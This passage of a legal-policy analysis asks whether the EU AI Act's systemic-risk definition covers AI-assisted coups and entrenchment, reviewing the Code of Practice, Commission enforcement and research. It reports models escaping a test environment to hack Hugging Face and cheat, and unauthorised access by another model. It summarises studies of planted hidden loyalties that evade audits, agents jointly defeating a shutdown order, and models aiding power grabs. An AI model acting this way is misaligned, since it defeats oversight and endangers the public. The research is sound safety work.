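The Commission and the AI Board, where the Member States are represented, both found the Code adequate at the start of August 2025. The test in Article 56(6), as it then stood, was whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The finding means that the Code as a whole is a suitable way to meet those obligations, but not that the Commission or the Member States examined every example in Appendix 1.1 and agreed that it can be a systemic risk.

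This finding covers the whole Code, including the part of Measure 2.1 under which signatories look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code requires them to assess fully. A provider that skips that part is not following the Code that the authorities found adequate, so it could not use the finding to argue that assessing the four risks is enough.

### Two opposite objections

Critics have attacked the Code both for adding to the Act and for leaving out too much of it. Martin Ebers argues that a code may only clarify the Act's obligations. Ebers had outside evaluations in mind, but the argument could also apply to concentration of power, a phrase that appears nowhere in the Act. A provider might therefore argue that the drafters invented a new duty.

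This objection, which rests on Ebers's principle, is stronger against the four specified risks in Appendix 1 than against the list of examples that includes concentration of power. Article 56 provides for codes to identify the "type and nature of the systemic risks at Union level", so the drafters were doing what the Act told them to do when they listed examples. The Act's definition also still applies to those examples, and a signatory can find that concentration of power doesn't meet it. But signatories must treat the four specified risks as systemic without checking each condition of the definition for their own model.

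In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for every provider, including those that don't sign the Code, so the lists of risks might belong in the AI Office's own guidelines. The drafters kept the lists in the Code, so the only official list that mentions concentration of power is in a document that providers can decline to sign.

Critics from the other side object that the Code neglects fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues argue this, as does *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis of the March draft by the digital-rights organisation CDT. CDT objected that the drafters had made risks to fundamental rights optional and had set up two hurdles. A model first has to qualify as a systemic-risk model, and then each risk has to be specific to its high-impact capabilities. CDT argued that this encourages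 providers to sidestep such risks, and that the Code should consider the scale of a model's impact as well as its new abilities.

In March, the drafters answered that other laws, including the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and EU data protection law, deal with some of these risks better. CDT replied that these laws leave large gaps. The Digital Services Act's risk assessments apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires no assessment of fundamental rights. CDT's reply is even stronger for power seizures, because a company can sell a model that is very good at planning coups without running a large platform, and data protection law barely covers a plan to seize the state broadcaster.

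CDT also disputed the idea that harm to rights is unrelated to frontier capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could also be more prejudiced against it. The same reasoning applies to entrenchment, since a model that understands people's messages better is also more useful to a government that wants to find its critics.

When the Code came out, the chairs defended its narrow focus in a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They described the link to the most advanced capabilities as the "core component" of the Act's definition and urged the Commission to state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. The wording of Article 3(65) supports the chairs' reading more than CDT's. CDT's alternative may be better policy, but it would leave the word "specific" in the definition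 with no effect.

The final Code addressed some of the critics' objections. Fundamental rights are now one of the five types of risk that signatories must consider, and the Code has dropped the label "potential consideration". But specificity is still an essential characteristic, so CDT's second hurdle remains. One of CDT's practical complaints also still applies. Outside evaluators test a model for the systemic risks that its provider has identified, so if the provider screens out concentration of power at the start, the Code does not assign any evaluator to check that decision.

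### What signatories have published

The frameworks that large signatories published in 2025 gave little sign that the companies were treating concentration of power as a systemic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which predates the final Code, tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Neither had a category for AI that helps people seize or entrench power.

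A company may still have considered the risk in private. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Office receives the full versions, with a narrow exception for redactions that national security laws require. It can therefore see whether a signatory analysed concentration of power and rejected it for good reasons or never considered it, but the public usually can't.

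The signatories' joint work with the Commission has focused on the specified risks, at least in the meeting that Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes. At that meeting, the third held by a taskforce of signatories, participants discussed how to build realistic test scenarios for harmful manipulation and how to forecast when models will reach higher risk tiers. The Commission was also considering forecasts that combine estimates from across the industry. Those forecasts will leave out concentration of power unless a signatory has chosen to define tiers for it.

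## How the Commission and the AI Office have read the definition so far

The Commission does not appear to have said publicly whether an AI-assisted power seizure is a systemic risk. Nearly all its examples are among the four risks that the Code of Practice specifies, and its enforcement since August 2026 has concentrated on hacking, security and copyright. This does not exclude power seizures from the definition, but a provider that relied only on the Commission's conduct would probably not think it had to test for them.

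### The guidelines and the official examples

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission quotes Article 3(65) in full once and otherwise gives only the short paraphrase mentioned earlier, which leaves out the listed interests. The guidelines do not explain how a risk affects the Union market or spreads down the value chain, and they do not list systemic risks.

The Commission expects the bar for high-impact capabilities to change as models improve. To judge whether a model is among the most advanced, it considers benchmark scores and how far the training compute exceeds the threshold. In the Commission's view, a provider that shows its model lacks high-impact capabilities has also shown that the model presents no systemic risks, because those risks are specific to those capabilities. A mid-range model that was very good at planning coups could therefore leave the stricter class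 without anyone assessing that ability, unless the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII.

The Commission also reads the Act broadly on two other points that matter for power seizures. It treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, and including everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. The provider must assess systemic risks throughout that lifecycle, so the assessment has to cover even a hidden loyalty that an executive plants in an update a year after launch.

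According to the FAQ on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a company's internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market at least where that use is essential for providing a product or service to others in the EU, or where it affects the rights of people there. If a chief executive did not sell the company's best model but used it to help a faction take over a Member State, that use would affect many people's rights, so the model could come under Article 55 even though it had no customers. This only slightly narrows the gap that exclusive access seemed to open, because if the harm done by the plot is the only link to the EU, the duty to assess the risk may not begin until the plot is under way.

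The European Commission comes closest to listing systemic risks in its official questions and answers on the Act. It writes that the most advanced models could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or large cyberattacks, escape human control, or "enable the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". These are the Code's four specified risks in slightly different words. The Commission introduces them with "for example", so the list is open. It also begins the document by describing democracy and the rule of law as things the Act aims to protect. None of its examples is about either, although recital 110 of the Act mentions democratic processes.

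The AI Office's spending also shows its priorities. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including ways to test models for particular risks. Four of the six lots match the specified risks. Another covers "sociotechnical" risks, and the last is for evaluating AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. The term "sociotechnical" is broad enough that a contractor could perhaps develop a test for help with coups, but it doesn't specifically suggest one. The tender affects which risks the AI Office will be able to measure, though it does not interpret the law. The Office will struggle to challenge a company's assessment of a risk for which it has no test of its own.

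### What the Commission has enforced since August 2026

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four articles of the Act that give the Commission its powers over providers. Under Article 91 the Commission can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model and require access to it. Under Article 93 it can order a provider to reduce risks, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, usually after a "structured dialogue" in which the provider may offer commitments. Under Article 101 it can fine providers, including for false or incomplete answers.

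The definition of systemic risk matters most under Article 93, which lets the Commission order a provider to mitigate a risk when its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level. If an evaluation showed that a model was very good at planning coups, the provider's lawyers would first dispute whether that risk was systemic.

The unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before these powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is not many for the four specified risks, let alone others. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 also do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. Because the Commission counts every version from one pre-training run as the same model, a version released today under a new name may also have until then.

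The first formal requests, of 24 August, had the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that those with systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen described the subjects to the news outlet Euractiv. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wanted to know:

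- how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outside safety advice
- how they monitor the use of a model once the public has it

The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It did not send requests to some leading developers in this round because it was already talking to them.

In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. A model from Anthropic gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission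 had demanded information from both companies by 9 October. The AI Office did so because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

In November the Commission sent follow-up questions about how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open before the end of the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

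None of these accounts mentions power seizure or concentration of power. Some of the August questions would still be useful against a power seizure. A company that monitors how people use its model might notice a military officer planning a coup with it, and an outside evaluator with good access might find a hidden loyalty in the model. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool, which an engineer could use to report a chief executive who orders a hidden loyalty planted. But nobody has reported the AI Office asking whether companies look for coup planning or hidden loyalties.

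Virkkunen's public statements are about people losing control of AI, rather than using it to seize power. In a speech in Dublin in October, she said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". A model that helps a general overthrow the government is still under human direction. Even campaigners for tougher enforcement describe the problem in similar terms. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and a number of researchers point to cyberattacks and loss of control as the year's main change in systemic risk. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, a complaint that applies well to concentration of power.

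The hacking cases could still matter for power seizures because the Act's scope is disputed. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing, and lawyers disagree, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). If the Act's exemption for research and development before release protects OpenAI and Anthropic, it would also protect a company whose leaders kept an unreleased model for their own political use. If the Commission instead establishes that the duties already apply inside the laboratory, the same argument could be used against a disloyal executive.

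### What the Commission did when a law named elections

A case is much easier to start when the law names the danger, as the Digital Services Act shows. Article 34 requires very large platforms and search engines to assess several kinds of systemic risk, including negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security". *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) notes that the Act never defines systemic risk. A definition is hardly needed for elections, because Article 34 lists them explicitly.

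On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election after a campaign that relied heavily on TikTok. On 5 December the Commission ordered TikTok to preserve data relevant to elections. The next day Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the vote, after the government released intelligence documents describing a coordinated campaign on the platform. On 17 December the Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok. It is investigating whether TikTok did enough about coordinated manipulation of its recommendation system, and about political advertising and paid political content.

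The Commission opened its case against TikTok only eleven days after the annulment of the Romanian election. It did not have to show that manipulating the election affects the Union market, that the risk was specific to TikTok's most advanced features, or that the risk could spread down a value chain. The dispute could therefore begin with whether TikTok had assessed the risk properly and done enough about it. Under the AI Act, a provider facing a similar accusation could first contest each of those conditions.

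Even with the clearer wording, the Commission does not seem to have announced a decision in the TikTok election case since Romania reran the election in May 2025. When the law names a risk, a company must deal with it, but the Commission still has to prove that the company did so badly. That means working out what the recommendation system did and what a reasonable platform would have done instead.

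A provider could also use the comparison to argue that lawmakers deliberately left elections out, since they wrote "electoral processes" into a definition of duties in 2022 and omitted the phrase from Article 3(65) two years later. But they kept "public security", which appears in both laws, and put "democratic processes" in the recital. The AI Act's definition also sets general conditions instead of listing particular dangers, so it doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks either.

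### Three approaches open to the AI Office

Carey argues that the AI Act's vague definition makes uncertainty about AI a permanent part of the law rather than reducing it. The compute threshold determines which models are covered, but not which dangers the lawmakers wanted to prevent. In Carey's account, much of that decision passes to the companies that build the models, through their own risk assessments and their part in drafting the Code. Carey expects them to favour risks they can quantify and model technically, and cites the demotion of fundamental rights in the March 2025 draft of the Code.

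This applies well to power seizure, because a laboratory can count how many software flaws a model exploits but has no comparable measure of whether a model makes an officer more likely to betray the constitution. The final Code, published after Carey's article, partly reversed that demotion, so companies have a little less influence over the definition than the article suggests. The Commission can also reject a provider's analysis, but that power only matters if the Commission has a view of its own, and there are at least three views it could take.

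In a hypothetical plot, a model helps some colonels in four ways: it shuts down the phone network, persuades a garrison commander, plans whom to arrest and in what order, and runs the ministries after the civil servants walk out. The table shows what the provider would have to assess under each approach.

| Help from the model | Four-risk approach | Pathway approach | Stand-alone approach |
|---|---|---|---|
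| Shutting down the phone network | As a cyberattack; the harm is the outage | As a cyberattack; the harm includes the fall of the government | As part of the plot |
| Persuading a garrison commander | As manipulation in general | As manipulation; the harm includes the fall of the government | As part of the plot |
| Planning the arrests | Not assessed | Not assessed | As part of the plot |
| Running the ministries | Not assessed | Not assessed | As part of the plot |

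Under the *four-risk approach*, the AI Office checks only the specified risks in practice. This is closest to what the Office has done so far, and it is defensible: tests for those risks exist, the evaluation unit is small, and the Commission has said that for companies that sign the Code, it will focus on whether they follow it. The drawback is that a signatory could dismiss concentration of power in two sentences without the AI Office following up.

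This approach would be hard to challenge in court. Providers benefit from it and so have little reason to sue, and members of the public can rarely sue the Commission for failing to act against a company. A Member State or the European Parliament could bring such a case, but the courts usually give the Commission wide discretion over which infringements to pursue. The approach is therefore defensible as a way to set priorities, but it would be much weaker as an interpretation of the Act, because nothing in Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to four kinds and the Code also directs signatories to look for others.

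Under the *pathway approach*, a power seizure is covered if it happens through one of the specified risks. Including it mainly changes the estimate of that risk's severity. A six-hour telephone outage is normally a nuisance, but during a coup it may stop the prime minister from reaching loyal troops. The AI Office could ask providers to include such cases in the scenarios they already write for cyber offence and harmful manipulation, without having to prove that a coup is itself a systemic risk.

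The Code ties its tiers for cyber offence to what a model can do, regardless of what an attacker wants. A provider might object on that basis, but the objection would probably fail because the Act defines risk by the severity of harm as well as its probability.

The pathway approach would miss a lot, though. In the earlier invented example, a frontier model raised the officers' chance of success from 2% to 9%. If two of those seven percentage points came from hacking and persuasion and five from planning and staffing, the provider would record a rise to 4% and might well find it acceptable. This split is crude, since a good plan also makes the hacking more useful. A hidden loyalty also fits the approach badly, because the person who planted it never loses control of the model.

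The *stand-alone approach* treats power seizure as a systemic risk in its own right. Its support comes from recital 110, the interests listed in Article 3(65), and the Code's mention of concentration of power. It is the only approach that requires a provider to assess the whole plot. It would also take a lot of work, because someone would have to develop the tests and decide how much help with a coup is too much.

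Judging how easily someone could overthrow or capture a national government would also be politically awkward for the Commission, because some governments would resent the assessment. Even a government that was entrenching itself would have a representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission on how to apply the Act.

A serious legal challenge is most likely on this point. A provider that the Commission fined for ignoring power seizure could challenge the fine in the EU's General Court and appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. It would dispute whether the risk meets the definition's requirements for specificity, market impact and propagation, and argue that national security is the Member States' responsibility. It would probably also argue that it had no fair warning, since neither the Commission's guidelines nor the official examples mention power seizure. Meta, which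 didn't sign the Code, could make that last argument more convincingly than a company that did.

The stand-alone approach nevertheless fits the Act better than the other two, as long as the facts meet the definition's conditions. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by its effects, and gives no reason to count the hacking in a coup but not the planning. The sensible way to adopt this approach would be for the AI Office to request information before it imposes fines. It could use its next requests to ask every provider of a systemic-risk model how it analysed concentration of power and why it reached its conclusion. This would take little effort, and the answers would show whether the providers have examined the risk.

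### How an alert or new guidance could settle the choice

The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, could push the Office to decide whether the definition covers AI-assisted seizures of power. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a *qualified alert* if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at Union level. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

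Those words don't include "systemic", so the panel could issue an alert about coups without first deciding what Article 3(65) means. If an experiment found that retired officers planned far better takeovers with a particular model than without it, the panel could send the results to the AI Office, and the Commission could then run its own evaluation of the model. A frontier model would normally be in the stricter class already, so the alert's purpose would be to prompt that evaluation.

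An alert would not bind the Commission, which "may" use its powers in response. To order the provider to reduce the risk, however, the Commission would have to decide whether the risk was systemic and give reasons, which the provider could challenge in court. A single alert could therefore lead to the first ruling on Article 3(65), if it were well documented and described a specific risk rather than the general danger of tyranny.

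New guidance would be quicker and would reach every provider at once. The Commission can amend its guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and has promised to take account of enforcement and any Court rulings. If the guidelines stated that a power seizure can be a systemic risk, providers could no longer complain that they lacked fair warning. To be of much use, the guidance should also explain which older model to compare a new one with, whether a provider has to show economic harm, and whether a dangerous capability meets the propagation condition by passing into other companies' products.

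The guidelines don't bind providers, and the Commission accepts that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, and under the Court's case law it can't depart from its own published rules in a particular case without a good reason. If the guidelines covered power seizure, the AI Office would find it hard to ignore a provider that had never considered the subject. If they excluded it, fining such a provider would be close to impossible until the Commission changed them.

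The Commission could also encourage a change to the Code, for example by making concentration of power a fifth specified risk. It has said that it will consider formal updates at least every two years, which points to the summer of 2027. If there is an imminent threat of "large-scale irreversible harm", it will consider issuing rapid guidance or a rapid update to the Code, though the signatories would have to agree to the update. A coup could be that kind of threat, but guidance on how to assess the risk would be of little use once the coup had begun.

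## Evidence that advanced models could help a faction take power

If the AI Office accused a provider of ignoring the risk of power seizures, the provider could dispute the facts as well as the law, arguing that nobody has shown that AI models help people take over countries. The Commission would not have to wait for a coup, because foreseeable effects count, but it would need more than a plausible scenario. On the level reading, it would have to show that frontier models significantly increase the risk of a takeover.

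It would also help to explain why nobody reverses the takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might lead to catastrophe, points out that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself. Anyone who claims that it leads to catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. The Act sets a lower bar, because a significant impact on the Union market need not be catastrophic or permanent. But a coup that collapses quickly does much less harm than one that lasts, so the same explanation matters for estimating severity.

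The ideal evidence would be an uplift study of coup planning that compared a frontier model with an older model and with no model. Nobody appears to have published one. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it concerns whether models will agree to help, which is easier to measure than whether their help is useful.

### What experts have said

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources of risk. It draws on 86 documents about large-scale risks from AI, which three researchers selected after independently screening all 1,452 unique results from a search of three academic databases.

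One of the review's categories is "Power", which it defines as the concentration of "military, economic, or political power" in those who possess or control AI. The Code of Practice names "concentration of power" without defining it. Eight months before the final Code came out, the review used almost the same phrase for military and political power as well as economic power. This makes a purely economic reading of the Code harder to defend, though nothing shows that its drafters took the phrase from the review. The review's sources of risk also include surveillance, the use of AI by totalitarian regimes and the ability of AI to replace people, which is the basis of Forethought's worry about loyal AI workforces.

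The taxonomy shows that researchers have already described the risk, which is good evidence that it is foreseeable but not evidence that it is real. Uuk and colleagues say that they describe the literature without judging how plausible any of the risks are. Many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, and search terms such as "existential risk" and "catastrophic harm" tend to find authors who are already worried. The taxonomy also quotes Article 3(65) but treats any large-scale threat to society as systemic, without checking each category against the article's conditions.

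In a companion survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures that providers could take against such risks. The experts worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, or discrimination. About 41% came from universities, 40% from non-profits and only 8% from industry. They rated each measure against four risks taken from recital 110, including harm to democratic processes.

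The main results give the range of expert agreement across the four risks, so the lowest figure in each range is the minimum for the risk to democratic processes. At least 70% of the experts agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce that risk, and at least 70% agreed that risk assessments before release would. At least 66% agreed that protecting whistleblowers would reduce it, and at least 62% agreed that outside audits of models before release would.

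These figures assume that the law requires the measures and competent regulators oversee them. The experts did not estimate how likely a coup is or whether AI makes one easier. Both studies date from November 2024, before most of the models and experiments discussed below, and no newer expert survey seems to have covered power seizures directly.

### A loss of control worked out on paper

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, a more theoretical paper, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) imagine that a government has lawfully ordered a high-risk military AI program to stop. Five AI agents run the computers it used: a planner, a scheduler, a cyber-defence agent, an identity manager and a "continuity controller", which restarts important programs that have gone down. They ask whether the program can start running again despite the order.

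From the starting position, no single agent can restart the stopped program, but several agents together can do so without breaking any rules. In one route, the scheduler labels the program critical and makes a standby copy. The stop order covers only the copies that existed when the government gave it, so the controller can then restart the new one. In another, the planner labels the program critical and the cyber-defence agent flags the official behind the order as suspicious. The flag cancels the order, and the controller restarts the original program.

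Five agents can form 31 groups, counting single agents as groups. Eight of them contain both the scheduler and the controller, and two more can use the other route, so 10 of the 31 can defeat the order. A reviewer who checked the agents one at a time from the starting position would find nothing wrong. A provider could likewise find nothing wrong if it tests its model alone when governments will run many copies together.

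Sahoo and Shenk worked out this result by hand, without code or experiments. Their agents have fixed permissions and don't learn or plan, so the result shows what a badly designed system would allow, not what real models would do. It is also weak evidence that the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, because five simple scripts with the same permissions could defeat the order too. Capability matters only indirectly, since a government is unlikely to give such jobs to a model that does them badly.

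The paper's account of politics is more useful for interpreting the Act. It distinguishes a coup from *authoritarian consolidation*, in which people who already hold power use AI to escape accountability and narrow the space for opposition, which is close to what entrenchment means here. A coup needs organised support inside institutions, enough force to make people comply, and the removal of the existing executive. Consolidation also needs a human political project, but the executive stays in office. Sahoo and Shenk think consolidation is probably more plausible than a coup carried out using AI. If they are right, a provider that tests only whether its model could help with a coup is testing for the less likely danger.

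They also distinguish a lawful government losing control of AI from humanity losing control of it. A faction can fully control a group of AI agents that the lawful authorities no longer control. The Code's specified risk of loss of control also fails to cover this case, because the agents still obey the people directing them.

### Whether models help when someone asks

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with gaining or removing power. In some requests, the user wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. In others, the user wanted somebody else to lose power. In the rest, the user wanted to take somebody else's power for themselves, which the researchers call power grabbing. The researchers also wrote 192 control requests that involve no shift of power but that models might refuse for other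 reasons.

| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| Take power from someone else (all cases) | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a society | 41.3% |
| Control requests | 20.3% |

The models were more cautious when a whole society stood to lose power, but they still gave some help in almost 59% of those cases. They also refused requests about government more often than average. Overall refusal rates ranged from about 1% to about 35% across models. Whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant made only a small difference, which matters for entrenchment because people who entrench their power are already dominant.

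Martorell and colleagues' 59% figure measures how often models engaged with a request, not whether the answers would help a plotter succeed. It is also not specific to coups, since the requests cover fiction, universities and business as well as government. The requests don't mention any particular means, so some users could be pursuing power lawfully. Each test was a single message to a model with its reasoning switched off, and partial help counted as help.

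The requests in Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* are closer to entrenchment. Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians, such as building a mass surveillance system or targeting a company's critics, and presented them at six levels of difficulty, based on how hard they are for a model to recognise. The levels range from direct requests to requests for a routine software change, where only the surrounding code reveals what the software is for.

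Hall tested five models in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Grok, for example, designed a court reform that would end judicial independence while looking like modernisation. When the purpose of a request was evident only from the code, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without comment, and Claude added logging to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics.

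AI models scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human judges. Newer models may also behave differently. The bigger problem for the legal argument is that fixing a database bug doesn't take a frontier model. A government that wants a social credit system can get much of that help from older models or ordinary programmers, so the risk these results show may not be specific enough on the level reading. Designing a plausible court reform is a better candidate, but Hall didn't compare the quality of different models' designs.

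A provider has to keep assessing a risk even where its safeguards work, so it couldn't stop even if its model had a high refusal rate. Low refusal rates show that a provider can't dismiss the risk on the ground that its model would never help someone seize power.

Refusals can also work in favour of the people in power. A model that is reluctant to help people evade a junta's rules, but will maintain the junta's software, makes the junta a little harder to remove. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports tests in which users wanted to get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models gave usable advice in only 24.6% of 19,430 answers, though the rate rose to 32.9% when the authority was illegitimate. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in *PowerBench*, which counts any significant assistance as help, while *Blind Refusal* counts only usable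 advice.

In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on requests drawn from more than 2,100 real information operations linked to authoritarian states. They conclude that frontier models could substantially help such operations. All but one of the Chinese models were less willing to help with accurate claims critical of China than with similar harmless claims, by 55 to 78 percentage points. The operations target foreign publics, so this is mainly evidence about interference abroad. But a model that withholds true criticism of a government would also be useful to that government at home.

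### Ability, which mostly means hacking

Developers publish much more about hacking than about any other skill a plotter might need. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model the company had released. Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the reported cyber tests, which is the kind of comparison needed under the level reading.

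*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, connects these skills to power seizures. It argues that as such models spread, smaller groups will be able to disrupt a country's politics by attacking important digital infrastructure, because the attacks will take less time and expertise. That is plausible, but a faction that can switch off a ministry's computers can't necessarily use them to govern. There is no comparable published evidence that models can help plan a takeover or run a captured state, and the specified risks leave out both of these activities.

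### Planting and finding a hidden loyalty

The experiments on hidden loyalties are more convincing because researchers have built models that have them. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) further trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to secretly favour a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would benefit the politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant.

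The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to, in at most 2.5% of those that lacked the right conditions, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician would have benefited. In ordinary conversations, the trained models were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

Lamerton and Roger then tried to detect the loyalty with five techniques that only need access to the model's answers, such as asking it directly about its loyalties or starting a confession for it to complete. Auditors who didn't know which politician the model favoured found the loyalty 0% of the time, even if they knew what kind of conversation would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, but some of the other techniques still never worked. An automated auditing tool that held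 longer conversations also failed to tell models with the loyalty from normal ones unless it was given the politician's name.

Checking the training data worked much better. Another AI model read samples of the training conversations and picked out the suspicious ones, although it became less precise when suspicious conversations made up a smaller share of the data. This supports the Code's requirement that signatories check their training data for tampering. It also shows the limits of an outside evaluator who can only talk to the finished model. But *A research agenda for secret loyalties* warns that an attacker with access to the training process could also compromise the model that checks the data.

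These experiments show that someone can plant a narrow loyalty in a model and that some common audits will miss it, but not that anyone could build the disloyal model in Forethought's scenarios, which would decide for itself when and how to help its master. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes that as an open question. Detection may also improve. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, so that researchers can compare ways of finding them.

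The most informative result for the specificity condition is that the loyalty worked equally often in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, and in the largest, with 32 billion. The case for coverage therefore still rests on the extra damage a more capable disloyal model could do, which nobody has measured yet.

The damage will also depend on what governments use the models for. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy report on backdoors and hidden loyalties, more than 60% of US federal employees now use AI every day, and agencies are bringing it into intelligence analysis and military operations. Most of that use is probably mundane, and the figure doesn't cover Europe, but such widespread use makes it foreseeable that a government would end up using a disloyal model.

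No one has publicly proved that a company planted such a loyalty in a commercial model. The nearest case is in the 2026 position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, which reports that a frontier model in public use systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behavior doesn't prove intent, but it shows that a model on the market can defer to one person in a way its users might not expect.

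### What the standard tests leave out

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well common public benchmarks cover the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. The researchers used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, mostly tests of general knowledge, reasoning and bias, into the Code's categories. The model's answers agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions.

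More than 100,000 of the questions related to false statements, but very few addressed the capabilities that matter for a power seizure. The middle column of the table gives examples of where each of these capabilities might be used.

| Capability | Possible use in a power seizure | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term planning and strategy | Deciding whom to arrest and in what order | 851 |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Winning over a garrison commander | 642 |
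| Controlling physical systems | Directing robots or drones | 277 |
| Offensive cyber | Shutting down the phone network | 31 |
| Autonomy | Doing the work of officials who refuse | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | Keeping a hidden loyalty hidden | 0 |

Even these counts are generous, because a puzzle can require planning several steps ahead without showing whether a model could plan the occupation of a capital. But these benchmarks weren't designed to detect dangerous abilities, and companies run their own specialised tests. The study supports the modest conclusion that a provider can't rely on public benchmarks alone to detect such abilities.

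Prandi and colleagues also assigned the capabilities to the Code's four specified risks, because the Code doesn't. They assigned neither long-term planning nor control of physical systems to any of the four, so filling every gap under those risks would still leave coup planning untested.

Newer tests have filled part of the gap. *PowerBench* and Hall's scenarios now measure whether models are willing to help with power grabs and repression. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) compiles test results under the Code for nine developers and grades each one, from B+ for Anthropic to F+ for Mistral. One of its tests uses the F-scale, a mid-twentieth-century questionnaire that measures authoritarian personality. Another records whether models say they want power for themselves.

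A model's opinions about authority are a poor guide to how well it could help a general seize power. Whether it accepts or rejects the authoritarian statements on the questionnaire doesn't show whether it could write a good plan for a coup. According to the dashboard, a test for chemical and biological harm measures whether a model "agrees to help, not whether it could finish". Nearly every test of power seizure published so far also measures willingness rather than ability.

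### What has happened so far

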